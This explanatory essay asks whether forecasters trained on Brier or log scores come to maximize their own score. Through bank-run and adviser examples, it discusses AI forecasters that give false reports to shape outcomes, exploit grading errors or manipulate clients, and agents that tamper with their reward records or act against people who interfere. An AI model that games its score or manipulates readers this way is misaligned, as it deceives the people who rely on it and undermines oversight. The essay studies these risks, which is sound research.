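# Whether trained forecasters become maximizers of their own score

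## How forecasters are scored, and what maximizing the score would mean

A probability forecast states how likely an event is as a number between 0 and 1, which anyone can later check against what happened. Weather services have made such forecasts for decades. Language models now make them too, for elections, court rulings, tariffs and prices, and developers can train the models on the results because each resolved question has a known answer. A forecaster here means a system trained this way, which outputs probabilities for events and is scored once the outcomes are known. The probability it announces is its report, written p.

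Training of this kind favours reports that score well, but people disagree about what sort of system it produces. The system might choose its reports to improve its score, in which case it would also influence the events it forecasts if that helped. Or it might apply the habits and model of the world it learned in training, with the score playing no part in how it works. The two can behave identically on an ordinary test set. Telling them apart requires calculating what the score rewards, which is simple unless someone reads the forecast, because readers can act on it and change the outcome.

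### Proper scoring rules

The most common score is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, so a report of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives a useful baseline, the loss of 0.25 that an unskilled forecaster gets by answering 50% to every question.

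The other standard choice is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Here higher is better and zero is perfect. The two rules differ most for extreme probabilities. The Brier loss on a single question can never exceed 1, while a forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity.

Both rules are proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the standard definition. Suppose the event has probability q. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the report q itself, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier loss the proof takes one line. With probability q the event happens and the report costs (1 − p)²; otherwise it costs p². The expected loss is therefore

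q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is and does not depend on the report p. The forecaster can therefore improve the expected score only by reducing (p − q)², which is zero exactly when p = q. The expected log score, q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), is also maximized at p = q, the only point where its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero.

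The proof assumes that q is a fact about the world that the forecast does not affect. It shows what a forecaster should report to get the best score, but not whether a trained network is trying to get the best score.

### When the report changes the event

People act on published forecasts, and their actions can change the outcome. Machine-learning researchers have studied this effect since 2020 under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, collects everyday examples. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. A school district that predicts a student will drop out spends money on that student, which can keep the student in school and make the prediction wrong. A navigation system sends concert traffic down an empty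 back road until the road is full.

When a forecast can affect the event, a response function f(p) replaces the fixed probability q, where f(p) is the probability of the event once the forecaster has announced p. A report p is a fixed point if it is correct once announced, so that f(p) = p.

Take a widely read forecaster that publishes the probability that a certain bank will fail. Depositors see the number, and the higher it is, the more of them withdraw their money. Let f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. If the forecaster reports 0, the bank still fails one time in ten; if it reports 1, the bank fails nine times in ten. Solving p = 0.1 + 0.8p gives a single fixed point, p = 0.5. Putting f(p) where q stood gives the expected Brier loss:

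(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

| Report p | Probability of failure f(p) | Error of the report | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The only true report has the worst expected loss, 0.25, which is also the loss of a forecaster that answers 50% to everything. The reports 0 and 1 each have an expected loss of 0.10, even though each is wrong by 0.1. This happens because the unpredictability term, which was constant before, now changes with the report. A forecaster can therefore gain more by making the bank's fate predictable than it loses by misstating the probability. A report is score-optimal if it has the best expected score once its effect on the event is counted. Both 0 and 1 are score-optimal here, so the Brier loss does not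 favour the report that probably saves the bank over the one that probably sinks it.

If the depositors are half as sensitive to the forecast, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, the conflict disappears, because the fixed point is still 0.5 and is now also the best report. Weaker influence does not always remove the conflict. With f(p) = 0.1 + 0.4p, the true report is one sixth but the score-optimal report is 0, which is again wrong by 0.1. The scoring rule also affects the best report. In the original bank example, the log score gives a report of exactly 0 an infinite expected penalty, and the best report on the low side moves to about 0.04, at which the bank fails about 13% of the time.

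Oesterheld and colleagues use their own bank run example, in which a newspaper's AI makes the prediction and the response function is a curve with three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, the true reports 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected loss of 0.09. The lowest expected loss, 0.054, comes from announcing that the run is certain, after which it happens with probability 0.946. A forecaster that maximized its score would therefore probably cause a run, even though it could have truthfully reported 0.1 and made a run unlikely. They also prove, with bounds on the size of the error, that under fairly mild conditions a score-optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never true.

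Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that anyone can check whether a model is a fixed point by looking at that model alone, but identifying the optimum requires comparing every alternative and the reaction each would provoke. To find the report with the best score, the bank forecaster would have to know, or discover by chance, how depositors respond to numbers it has never published.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports online experiments on whether people adjust to what an AI predicts. The game was adapted from Newcomb's paradox, a decision puzzle in which someone has predicted your choice before you make it. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI system has predicted that the player will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that the player will take both. The player's choice cannot change the contents, so taking both boxes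 always brings $1 more than taking only Box B. In the second study, 15.3% of players took only Box B when a random generator had supposedly filled it. The share was 45.0% when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, and 42.0% when players had also chatted with the system first. No algorithm had predicted anything, so being told that an AI had done so was enough to change what players chose.

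Their fourth study is closer to the bank example. Its 201 participants played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For one group the AI always predicted "only Box B"; for the other it always predicted "both boxes". These arbitrary predictions matched 50.7% of choices at the start and 59.2% by the end. All of the gain came from the group that kept seeing "both boxes", where the share taking only Box B fell to 30.6%. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Players in that group may simply have learned from their results, since Box B was always empty and those who chose it alone earned nothing that round. Under either explanation, the predictions changed the behaviour they were about, so the response function was not flat, even though the predictor had no skill.

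Public forecasts of public events are very different from a laboratory game, and the evidence that they influence outcomes is thin. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) accept that published forecasts can influence outcomes in markets, but find that existing evaluations do not yet establish this effect for language-model forecasters. Some of those evaluations replay historical data, so the forecasts cannot affect the outcomes.

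### Three claims that the debate runs together

When someone asserts that a trained forecaster "maximizes its score", the assertion can mean at least three things.

Saying that a forecaster maximizes its score can mean that it scores well in training. This describes its track record and is often true of current systems. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on past news events and cut its Brier loss on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus from 0.247 to 0.179, well below the loss of a model seven times its size.

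Saying that a forecaster maximizes its score can mean that its reports are score-optimal even when they affect the event. This is a much stronger claim about behaviour, and a good track record on questions that no report could influence is not evidence for it. The claim concerns, for example, whether the forecaster would answer 0 or 1 when asked about the bank.

Or it can mean that the forecaster chooses its reports because it expects them to score well. This is score-seeking, a claim about what drives the system, and it does not follow from either of the other two meanings. A forecaster with an excellent record might work out how depositors will react and report 0.5 because that will be the true probability, even though this report incurs the worst possible loss. Another might give a score-optimal report only because it habitually rounds confident-sounding answers to 0 or 1. A third might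 aim only at its score but wrongly believe that nobody reads its forecasts. If it puts the bank's chances at even, it reports 0.5 and incurs a loss of 0.25, so it is score-seeking but about as far from score-optimal as it could be.

Alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) proposes a test for the general version of this idea in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, if the task is eating pizza, the agent would rather receive the reward and not eat than eat and receive no reward. Turner argues that policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement-learning algorithms commonly used for language models, do not generally produce such agents.

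A forecaster's task is to report the true probability, and its reward is the score. The test is then whether the forecaster reliably gives the better-scoring report over the true one when the two differ. In the bank example they differ because the report affects the outcome, but some readers might excuse an error of only 0.1. In a clearer case, the report has no effect on the outcome. Suppose the grader, the process that assigns the score, takes its outcomes from a news site, and the forecaster has good evidence that the site will wrongly list a solvent bank as failed. The true report is near 0 and the better-scoring report is near 1. Grading mistakes of this sort occur in practice. Turtel and colleagues had a second language model decide how each question had turned out, and they count its errors as noise in the training signal.

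Turner's definition is deliberately about behaviour, so an agent can meet it without representing reward or searching for it. That makes the definition easier to apply than a claim about motives, but also weaker. The forecaster that rounds everything to 0 or 1 would pass the bank version every time. Reward-seeking means behaviour that shifts with what the model believes its grader rewards, so a change in the scoring would separate this forecaster from a score-seeker. If both were told that the log score now applies, the score-seeker should move from 0 to about 0.04, while the rounder should stay at 0.

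### Three ways to train a forecaster

Which of these claims holds for a given system depends partly on how its developers trained it. There are three main methods, and most forecasters built on language models were trained with more than one.

Language models all start with next-token prediction. The model reads a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next. This is the log score with the sign reversed, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, so a language model is a forecaster under a proper scoring rule from the start of training. An optimizer then shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The text is fixed before training begins, so the model's predictions change neither the next word nor the next passage.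 Users ask for probabilities of events such as elections or bank failures only later, and this stage of training never scores those probabilities as forecasts of the events.

Supervised learning on resolved questions, those whose outcomes were settled before the model trained on them, narrows the training material to forecasting. Developers give the model the information available at some past date and train it to reproduce a target answer. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system of this kind for company takeovers. Its developers fine-tuned a model on historical deals, with targets for the written analysis of each deal, the probabilities of its possible outcomes, and the days to completion. They used their knowledge of how each deal ended to write better targets, but withheld from the model anything dated after the forecast. Developers can also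 use the score to filter training data. According to Turtel and colleagues, Halawi and colleagues (2024) had a model write several lines of reasoning for each question, kept those whose forecasts earned good Brier scores, and fine-tuned on them.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on the score, with no target answer to copy. The model writes several chains of reasoning on the same question, each ending in a probability, and the training program scores each one against the outcome. Suppose four attempts end in 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happened. With the negative Brier loss as the reward, they earn −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, an average of −0.30. The program subtracts the average, which leaves −0.34, −0.06, +0.14 and +0.26, and then makes the chains with positive numbers more likely and the others less likely. A single question therefore favours the boldest guess in the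 right direction, and training favours honest probabilities only over thousands of questions. Unlike supervised learning, according to Xu and colleagues, reinforcement learning may change the intermediate actions, such as what to search for, as well as the final number.

Developers have settled on proper scores for this purpose. *AlphaBet* (2026), a system published in October, uses the negative Brier loss plus a small reward for well-formed answers. Its developers prove that the extra reward leaves the best forecasting policy unchanged, provided some policy can both forecast optimally and give well-formed answers. Training may not reach the best policy, however. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same 120-billion-parameter model five times on the same 7,076 resolved questions, changing only the reward. All five rewards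 were strictly proper rules, so honest reporting was optimal under each, but the resulting forecasters differed somewhat. On 965 held-out questions, the Brier-trained model had a Brier loss of 0.165 and a calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) of 0.057. The model trained with a rule that concentrates its weight on probabilities near one half had 0.173 and 0.095, and the untrained model had 0.186 and 0.110. The main comparison rests on one training run per rule, so the exact ranking deserves little trust. Still, the five models would have agreed if each run had reached its theoretical optimum.

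*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on questions that are still open when it makes its forecasts, whereas the other studies use events that have already happened. At eight each evening, the system poses about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, and an agent searches the web and gives a probability for each. The following evening, the system looks up the answers, discards the roughly one third of questions it cannot yet settle, assigns the negative Brier loss to the stored forecasts as a reward, and updates the model. A forecast could in principle influence the event before it is scored. In practice, the forecasts are stored in a file that is not read by people who could affect the outcomes, such as a bank's depositors.

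## The case that capable forecasters become score maximizers

Some researchers expect that a capable enough forecaster trained on its score would choose its reports to maximize that score, even though its developers do not ask it to value the score. The oldest argument predates language models by decades and concerns what any consistent agent must be like. Other arguments start from how training works, what capable networks might compute internally, and what a forecaster could infer from its training data.

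### Coherence

Decision theorists describe a rational agent as one that maximizes expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent picks the option with the highest average, weighting each outcome's number by its probability. According to the coherence argument, an agent whose choices don't fit this description will sometimes needlessly give up things it values, so a very capable agent's choices should fit it.

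Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, begins with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Offered a slice of mushroom, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. The person ends up with the original slice and one penny less. This sequence of swaps is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, refusing every swap) does better in some respect the person cares about and worse in none.

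Choices between gambles can go wrong in the same way. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with both chances halved, as if a coin flip decided whether the person got to play. Yudkowsky can charge such a person a penny to switch gambles before the flip and another penny to switch back after it. He offers these cases as intuitive demonstrations and leaves the proofs to the technical literature. He concludes that if people cannot catch a powerful AI wasting resources like this, they should expect it to look, at least approximately, like a maximizer of expected utility.

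In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes how a machine might come to remove its own inconsistencies. Competition in markets and in nature pushes agents to remove only the inconsistencies that rivals currently exploit. A machine able to rewrite itself would look for all its flaws and remove each one that was easy enough to fix. The paper behind the talk, his *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), predicts that self-improving systems will also clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions.

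The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved an exact counterpart to this argument for forecasters scored by the Brier loss. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability of 0.6 that a bank will fail and 0.6 that it will survive. If the bank fails, the forecaster loses 0.16 on the first question and 0.36 on the second, or 0.52 in total. The total is the same if the bank survives. Reporting 0.5 for both loses 0.50 either way. De Finetti's dominance theorem generalizes this example to any finite set of reports that breaks the laws of probability. Some other set that obeys those laws always has a lower total loss, however events turn out. If a set of reports already obeys the laws, no other set has a lower total loss in every outcome.

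The proof is geometric. The two reports are the coordinates of a point in the plane, where (1, 0) represents the bank failing and (0, 1) represents it surviving. The total Brier loss is the squared distance from this point to the outcome that occurs. Reports that sum to 1 lie on the line segment between the two outcomes. A perpendicular from (0.6, 0.6) meets that segment at (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to both outcomes. By the Pythagorean theorem, moving there reduces the loss by the squared length of the perpendicular, 0.02. With more events, the segment becomes a higher-dimensional solid, and the same step works. *Probabilistic Coherence and Proper Scoring Rules* (Predd et al., 2009) extended the result to every continuous, strictly proper rule.

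The theorem also has a betting version. Yudkowsky imagines a market maker that will buy or sell, at its stated probability, a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens. If it prices the tickets for an event and its opposite at $0.60 each, it pays $1.20 for the pair and gets back $1, whatever happens to the bank.

A forecaster that maximizes its score on events it cannot affect must therefore give consistent probabilities. But the argument needs the converse, that a forecaster with consistent probabilities must be maximizing its score, and this is false. Reports of 0.5 and 0.5, of 0 and 1, and of 1 and 0 are all consistent, so de Finetti's theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them over the others, or to choose reports for their effect on depositors.

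A forecaster that did choose reports for their effects would sometimes break the laws of probability. In the original bank example, where f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, suppose depositors read only the reported probability of failure and not a second forecast, of survival. A score maximizer could report 1 for failure, which makes the true probability of failure 0.9, and then truthfully report 0.1 for survival. Its reports sum to 1.1, and its expected total loss is 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19. The best consistent pairs, 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, have an expected total of 0.20. De Finetti's construction replaces the inconsistent pair with 0.95 and 0.05, which loses less whether the bank fails or survives. But publishing 0.95 instead of 1 lowers the chance of failure from 0.90 to 0.86, and the expected total rises to about 0.26. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it compares losses within each outcome, and here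 the reports also change how likely each outcome is.

Critics have also attacked the general argument. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. This is true even of a robot that twitches at random. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which credits Shah with this point, adds that coherence puts pressure only on entities whose choices might thwart their own preferences. A forecaster that announces its best estimate out of habit counts as coherent because it maximizes a utility function that rewards announcing that estimate.

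Shah's objection leaves open that a machine could be goal-directed, but some other fact about it has to explain why it cares about outcomes. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that coherence still pushes agents towards goals, though it accepts that an apparent money pump may not be one. For example, a passenger who pays to fly away and pays again to fly home ends up back where they started, but wanted the trip.

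In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) makes a more technical objection. He reviewed the theorems cited for the argument and found none proving that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk pursuing dominated strategies. The best-known result, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, and it does not involve exploitation. Betting arguments do concern exploitation, but according to Thornley they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. De Finetti's theorem has the same limitation.

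Thornley thinks capable agents could reject completeness, the axiom that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. In his counterexample, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither, and still prefer neither after a dollar is added to the egg. If they had been indifferent, the extra dollar would have made them prefer the egg, so their preferences have a gap. Someone with such a gap could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. They can avoid this with a policy of never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley argues that this policy protects them from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences and, given some assumptions about foresight, never makes them act against a preference. A later post,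 *Let’s look for coherence theorems*, states the claim Thornley attacked more precisely and proves that version false in general.

A forecaster could have such a gap between truth and score. In the bank example, it might have no preference between a true report of 0.5 with an expected loss of 0.25 and a false report of 0 with an expected loss of 0.10, and it might still have none if the false report's expected loss fell to 0.09. This forecaster would not be a score maximizer, and if it followed Thornley's policy, nobody could exploit the gap.

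Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot that keeps a register of the games it has won. If its utility function refers to the register, the robot can increase the number without playing chess. He thinks this problem does not arise if the function refers to games actually won. He also argues that machines will protect whatever utility function they have, so a coherent forecaster that valued true reports would resist becoming one that valued its score. The argument from coherence therefore needs a separate reason to expect that the forecaster will come to value its score.

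### Selection

Training could supply that reason. If aiming at the score leads to better scores than aiming at the truth, training should favour it.

Suppose two forecasters agree on all but one question in a thousand. The exceptions resemble the earlier case of the news site, where a good forecaster can see that the grader will record a solvent bank as failed. On these questions, the truthful forecaster reports 0.02 and loses 0.96, while the other reports 0.98 and loses almost nothing. Averaged over all questions, the difference in loss is about 0.001. That is roughly an eighth of the difference Turtel and colleagues found between models trained with two different proper rules, so an evaluation might easily miss it. Yet each of these questions would push an optimizer toward the higher report.

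A weak model cannot predict which records will be wrong or how depositors will react, so it cannot use either to raise its score. A stronger model could exploit more of these opportunities, and longer training gives the optimizer more chances to find them. By this argument, the gap between a forecaster's actual reports and the score-optimal ones should keep shrinking as models become more capable and train for longer.

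Selection can also operate on whole forecasters. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists population-based training and economic competition among the ways a predictor could come to influence what it predicts. In population-based training, developers train many models side by side, discard poor performers and copy good ones. Clients also select forecasters when they leave firms with bad records. In the bank example, clients who compared only track records would prefer a forecaster that announces certain failure to a truthful one, even if neither they nor its developers wanted a bank run.

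Turner replies that selecting for score selects just as strongly for everything else that goes with a good score in training. If no report can affect the event and the grader records it correctly, a forecaster that aims at its score will give the same reports as one that aims at the truth, or one that computes good probabilities without aiming at anything. All three therefore receive the same scores, so selecting for score does not favor any of them. The behavioural selection model, an intermediate position in this debate, starts from this tie.

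Evolution is the usual example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on many copies of their genes, but did not produce people who try to maximize that number. People want food, sex, friends and the welfare of their children, all of which were correlated with reproductive success in the past. Many use contraception, which a maximizer of genetic fitness would avoid.

The comparison with evolution supports Turner less than it seems to. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have given them a desire for it. A language model has usually read about Brier scores and forecasting competitions before it answers its first training question, and training could build on that knowledge. The writer Gwern Branwen also notes that natural selection does not plan or model anything, yet it produced people who try to win at Go. The simplicity of a selection process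 therefore does not settle whether its products pursue goals.

Still, Turner's reply refutes the claim that more training is enough. Even a million correctly graded questions about past events would not separate aiming at truth from aiming at score, because both would earn the same grades. Enough questions on which the true answer and the highest-scoring answer differ could separate them, if the forecaster can recognize those questions. Even then, the optimizer would be selecting reports, and a model that had learned a long list of the grader's habitual mistakes could give the wrong answers the grader rewards without having any general goal of scoring well.

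### Learned search

A general motive would have an advantage over a long list if the forecaster used it to work out new answers. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training an ordinary network produces an optimizer, meaning a network that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that do well by an objective represented inside it. They expect varied tasks to encourage this, because a compact search procedure can handle more situations than a network could memorize.

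A forecaster of this kind would consider several possible reports, predict how readers would react to each, and announce the one with the highest expected score given those reactions. Hudson lists this first among the routes to influence and notes that the search might be designed or learned.

A forecaster can find a way to raise its score by misreporting with a simple calculation. Hudson retells an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) in which an adviser estimates the chance of success for two actions and a client takes whichever looks better. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the adviser reports both honestly, the client takes the better action and the adviser's expected log score is −0.69. If the adviser instead reports 20% for the better action and an honest 25% for the other, the client takes the other one and the expected score rises to −0.56. The client's chance of success is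 halved, but the outcome is easier to predict. Nobody can score the false report, because the client never tries the action it describes. The adviser needs to know only the two probabilities and the client's rule to find this strategy.

Training only on resolved questions would not remove this kind of search. A forecaster that searched for the best score would look honest throughout training because it could not affect past events. Once people acted on its forecasts, the same search could produce different answers. Hudson also lists the possibility that a model trained on historical data will later work in an environment where it knows it can influence the outcome.

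However, a network gains little from developing the search in ordinary forecasting. Once it has estimated the probability of an event it cannot affect, comparing alternative reports under a proper scoring rule takes extra computation and cannot improve the answer. A capable forecaster may well search for things like relevant precedents or explanations of the evidence, but it can judge those by how well they fit the facts. Hubinger and his co-authors themselves stress that a trained network's internal objective may differ from the one its developers used in training.

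Hudson's experiments show that models in a toy environment can learn to manipulate a decision maker, and that a different training objective can remove the behaviour. But training could reinforce such manipulation without the model comparing reports by expected score, so the experiments do not settle whether trained forecasters become score maximizers.

Gwern objects that Turner's argument covers too narrow a class of systems. It fits model-free methods, which strengthen actions that earned reward without predicting what an action will lead to, but it leaves out systems that plan. His main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which combines a network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Gwern argues that as the search gets deeper, errors in the network's evaluations affect the choice of move less and less, and the choice converges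 on whatever earns the reward. He points out that Go programs with this kind of search would give up territory when they were ahead, because the reward depended only on winning and not on the margin.

Turner disagreed even about AlphaZero. He replied that the network learns its evaluations from past rewards, so the whole system might be pursuing something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning. He would accept Gwern's description if most of the system's power came from searching directly on the reward signal. Developers could build a forecaster that works this way. A program that generates fifty reports, predicts the score of each and publishes the one with the best predicted score optimizes that prediction, whatever its network has learned.

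Gwern also argues that model-free training can produce a planner, and illustrates this with two levers, one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its habit. Suppose the same method instead trains a network that has a memory and sees the rewards it receives, while the reward keeps switching levers. After enough training, this network learns to track where the reward is. When the reward switches, it tries the old lever a few times, five in Gwern's example, and then changes over with no further update to its parameters.

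The second network depended on training in which it could see its rewards and the behaviour that earned them kept changing. In the reinforcement-learning procedure described earlier, by contrast, the model does not need to see its scores, and the same rule applies throughout.

Switching between proper rules would not add much pressure either, because on questions it cannot affect, a forecaster can do equally well without noticing which rule is in use. But under an improper rule, such as a loss equal to the absolute difference between report and outcome, the best report would be 1 for any event more likely than not and 0 for any less likely than not. A developer who mixed this rule with the Brier loss, and named the rule in each question, would directly train the forecaster to fit its reports to the grader. Forecasters built on language models might also bring this habit from earlier training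 on other tasks, so proper scoring during forecast training only partly protects against it.

### What a forecaster could infer from its data

If a forecaster did learn a goal from its training, the data would leave it unclear whether the goal concerned events or the records of events that the grader checks. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, argue that an advanced agent cannot resolve this kind of ambiguity as its designers would like.

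Cohen, Hutter and Osborne imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as a reward. The agent could explain all its past rewards either by the number the box displays or by the number the camera sees. It could test these explanations by holding a card with a higher number in front of the camera. The reward would go up, because it comes from the camera, and the agent would have evidence that it can raise its reward without improving the world. The three researchers argue that such an agent would try to take control of the camera and might then act against people who could interfere.

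For a forecaster, the event corresponds to the number on the box, and the grader's record corresponds to what the camera sees. The score always follows the record, so the hypothesis that the event matters and the hypothesis that the record matters predict different scores only when the record is wrong. Every grading error is therefore evidence against the first hypothesis, and no training question can be evidence against the second.

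Grading errors also affect forecasts that look honest. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of failing, and the grader would record the wrong outcome 2% of the time whether the bank failed or survived. The probability that the record shows a failure is 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%. Since the grader scores reports against the record, a proper scoring rule gives a report of 3% the best expected score. A forecaster can learn this correction by fitting its training data, as it learns anything else about the world. Its reports would then be score-optimal and describe the record instead of the bank, but they would not be evidence that the forecaster was seeking a good score.

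The argument for intervention requires much more than this ambiguity. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne state six assumptions, some about the agent and some about what is possible in its environment. A pure forecaster, which only announces probabilities and treats every question separately, meets few of them.

| Assumption | Does a pure forecaster meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do. | A very capable one may, since good forecasts require a good model of the world, including the people who record outcomes. |
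| The agent plans under uncertainty and acts rationally on the costs and benefits of learning. | No. It does not accept a worse score on one question to learn something useful for another. |
| The agent has no strong initial bias towards the goal its designers intended. | Unknown. |
| Experiments to tell the two goals apart cost the agent little. | Mostly no. It cannot choose to run them, although grading errors provide some evidence for free. |
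| An agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out. | The assumption does not help it, because its range of actions is a single number. |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is able to win. | It has no way to enter such a contest except through people who act on its forecasts. |

The assumption about bias is the hardest to judge. A language model learns from text in which "the bank failed" usually refers to a bank, and this might incline it to predict the event rather than the record of it. Forecasting questions often have the opposite effect because they name the source that will decide the answer. If the question is whether a particular site will list the bank as failed by Friday, the listing is itself the event to be forecast, and a forecaster that predicts the site's mistakes is answering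 the question as written.

The abilities to plan and act make the larger difference, and developers can add both. A forecasting agent that searches the web before it answers, like the one in *FutureWorld*, already chooses a series of actions, though it uses them to gather evidence. If developers rewarded such an agent for its total score over many linked questions, it could gain by giving up score on one forecast to learn how readers or graders respond. If they also let it post messages or edit web pages, it could change the record used to score a forecast about bank withdrawals, for example, without persuading any depositors to move their money.

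## The case that training builds heuristics and world models, not a wish to score

The opposing case starts from what a training step does to a network, rather than from what a forecaster would gain by aiming at its score. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward makes some kinds of action more likely in some kinds of situation, and that this does not by itself make the network aim at reward. If he is right, training a forecaster should produce a model of the world and habits such as checking how often banks fail or reading the balance sheet, none of which need refer to the score.

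### What a reward does to a network

Turner's first example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", "it will be fun to see everyone", and "if the slice is near my mouth, take a bite". None of these thoughts is about reward. Someone who ate the pizza because it would activate their reward circuitry would strengthen that thought instead. Turner accepts that a person could come to care mainly about reward this way, but only if the thought about reward was already influencing what they do.

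Policy-gradient training computes how to adjust each parameter to make an answer more likely, then multiplies that adjustment by the answer's reward minus the average reward. The Brier loss affects the update only through this multiplier. The network need not represent the score for this calculation to work, and no separate step teaches it to value reward.

Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true of policy-gradient methods in general. The gradient favours the parameters that would make a rewarded answer more likely, so training can strengthen a line of thought that played little part in producing that answer. Turner still expects updates to build on what a network already has, much as an animal that runs from wolves could easily learn to run from bears.

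Turner also suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds like something to want, with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing an updater button whenever it puts trash in a can, and the robot eventually becomes clever enough to understand the button and press it. Turner questions why it would, since pressing the button would only make the robot press it more often, and its training has never strengthened decisions made for that purpose. If the robot wants the trash put away, it even has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would turn it into a robot that neglects the trash.

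A system has this reason to avoid the button only if it has a goal and can foresee how training would change it. A forecaster made entirely of habits would have no such reason, but Turner's more basic claim, that the robot has no motive to press the button in the first place, could still apply to it.

One objection is that the robot might happen to think about reward while putting trash away early in training, and that training would then strengthen that thought. Turner replies that a robot in a blue room might just as well think that putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue. Nobody expects that thought to make the robot value blue walls. The comparison is a little unfair, because the wall stays blue whatever the robot does, while the reward depends on its actions, so thinking about reward could help it choose what to do.

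Turner argues that real learning systems, like people, won't go wherever the reward is highest, because they never try most of the actions open to them. An AI that tried every action once would quickly destroy itself. Some people expect reward maximization because mathematicians have proved that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to those that lead to it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world brought an enormous reward, that value would eventually reach the agent's present location, and the agent would travel there to take it.

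This is less of an obstacle for a forecaster, which could try every whole-number percentage on bank questions without harm. But if those questions are already resolved, it can't learn about its influence this way, because the outcome is the same whichever number it gives. To learn how depositors react, it would need many live questions about similar banks with similar readers.

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE. This generally covers forecasters trained by reinforcement learning on the Brier loss. Turner also remarks in the essay that a similar lesson applies to updates from a loss, which would extend the argument to supervised training. But he acknowledged in 2022 that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, as it does for every forecaster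 of this kind described so far.

The dispute is partly about whether the training procedure or the trained policy does the maximizing. Turner describes challenging Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio over a workshop talk that presented reward maximization as the default result of reinforcement learning and cited the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. A reader of Turner's account suggested that the two were talking past each other, since a training procedure can search for a policy that earns high reward without the policy itself searching for reward. Turner replied that Bengio's claims were about the trained policies and their behavior outside the training data.

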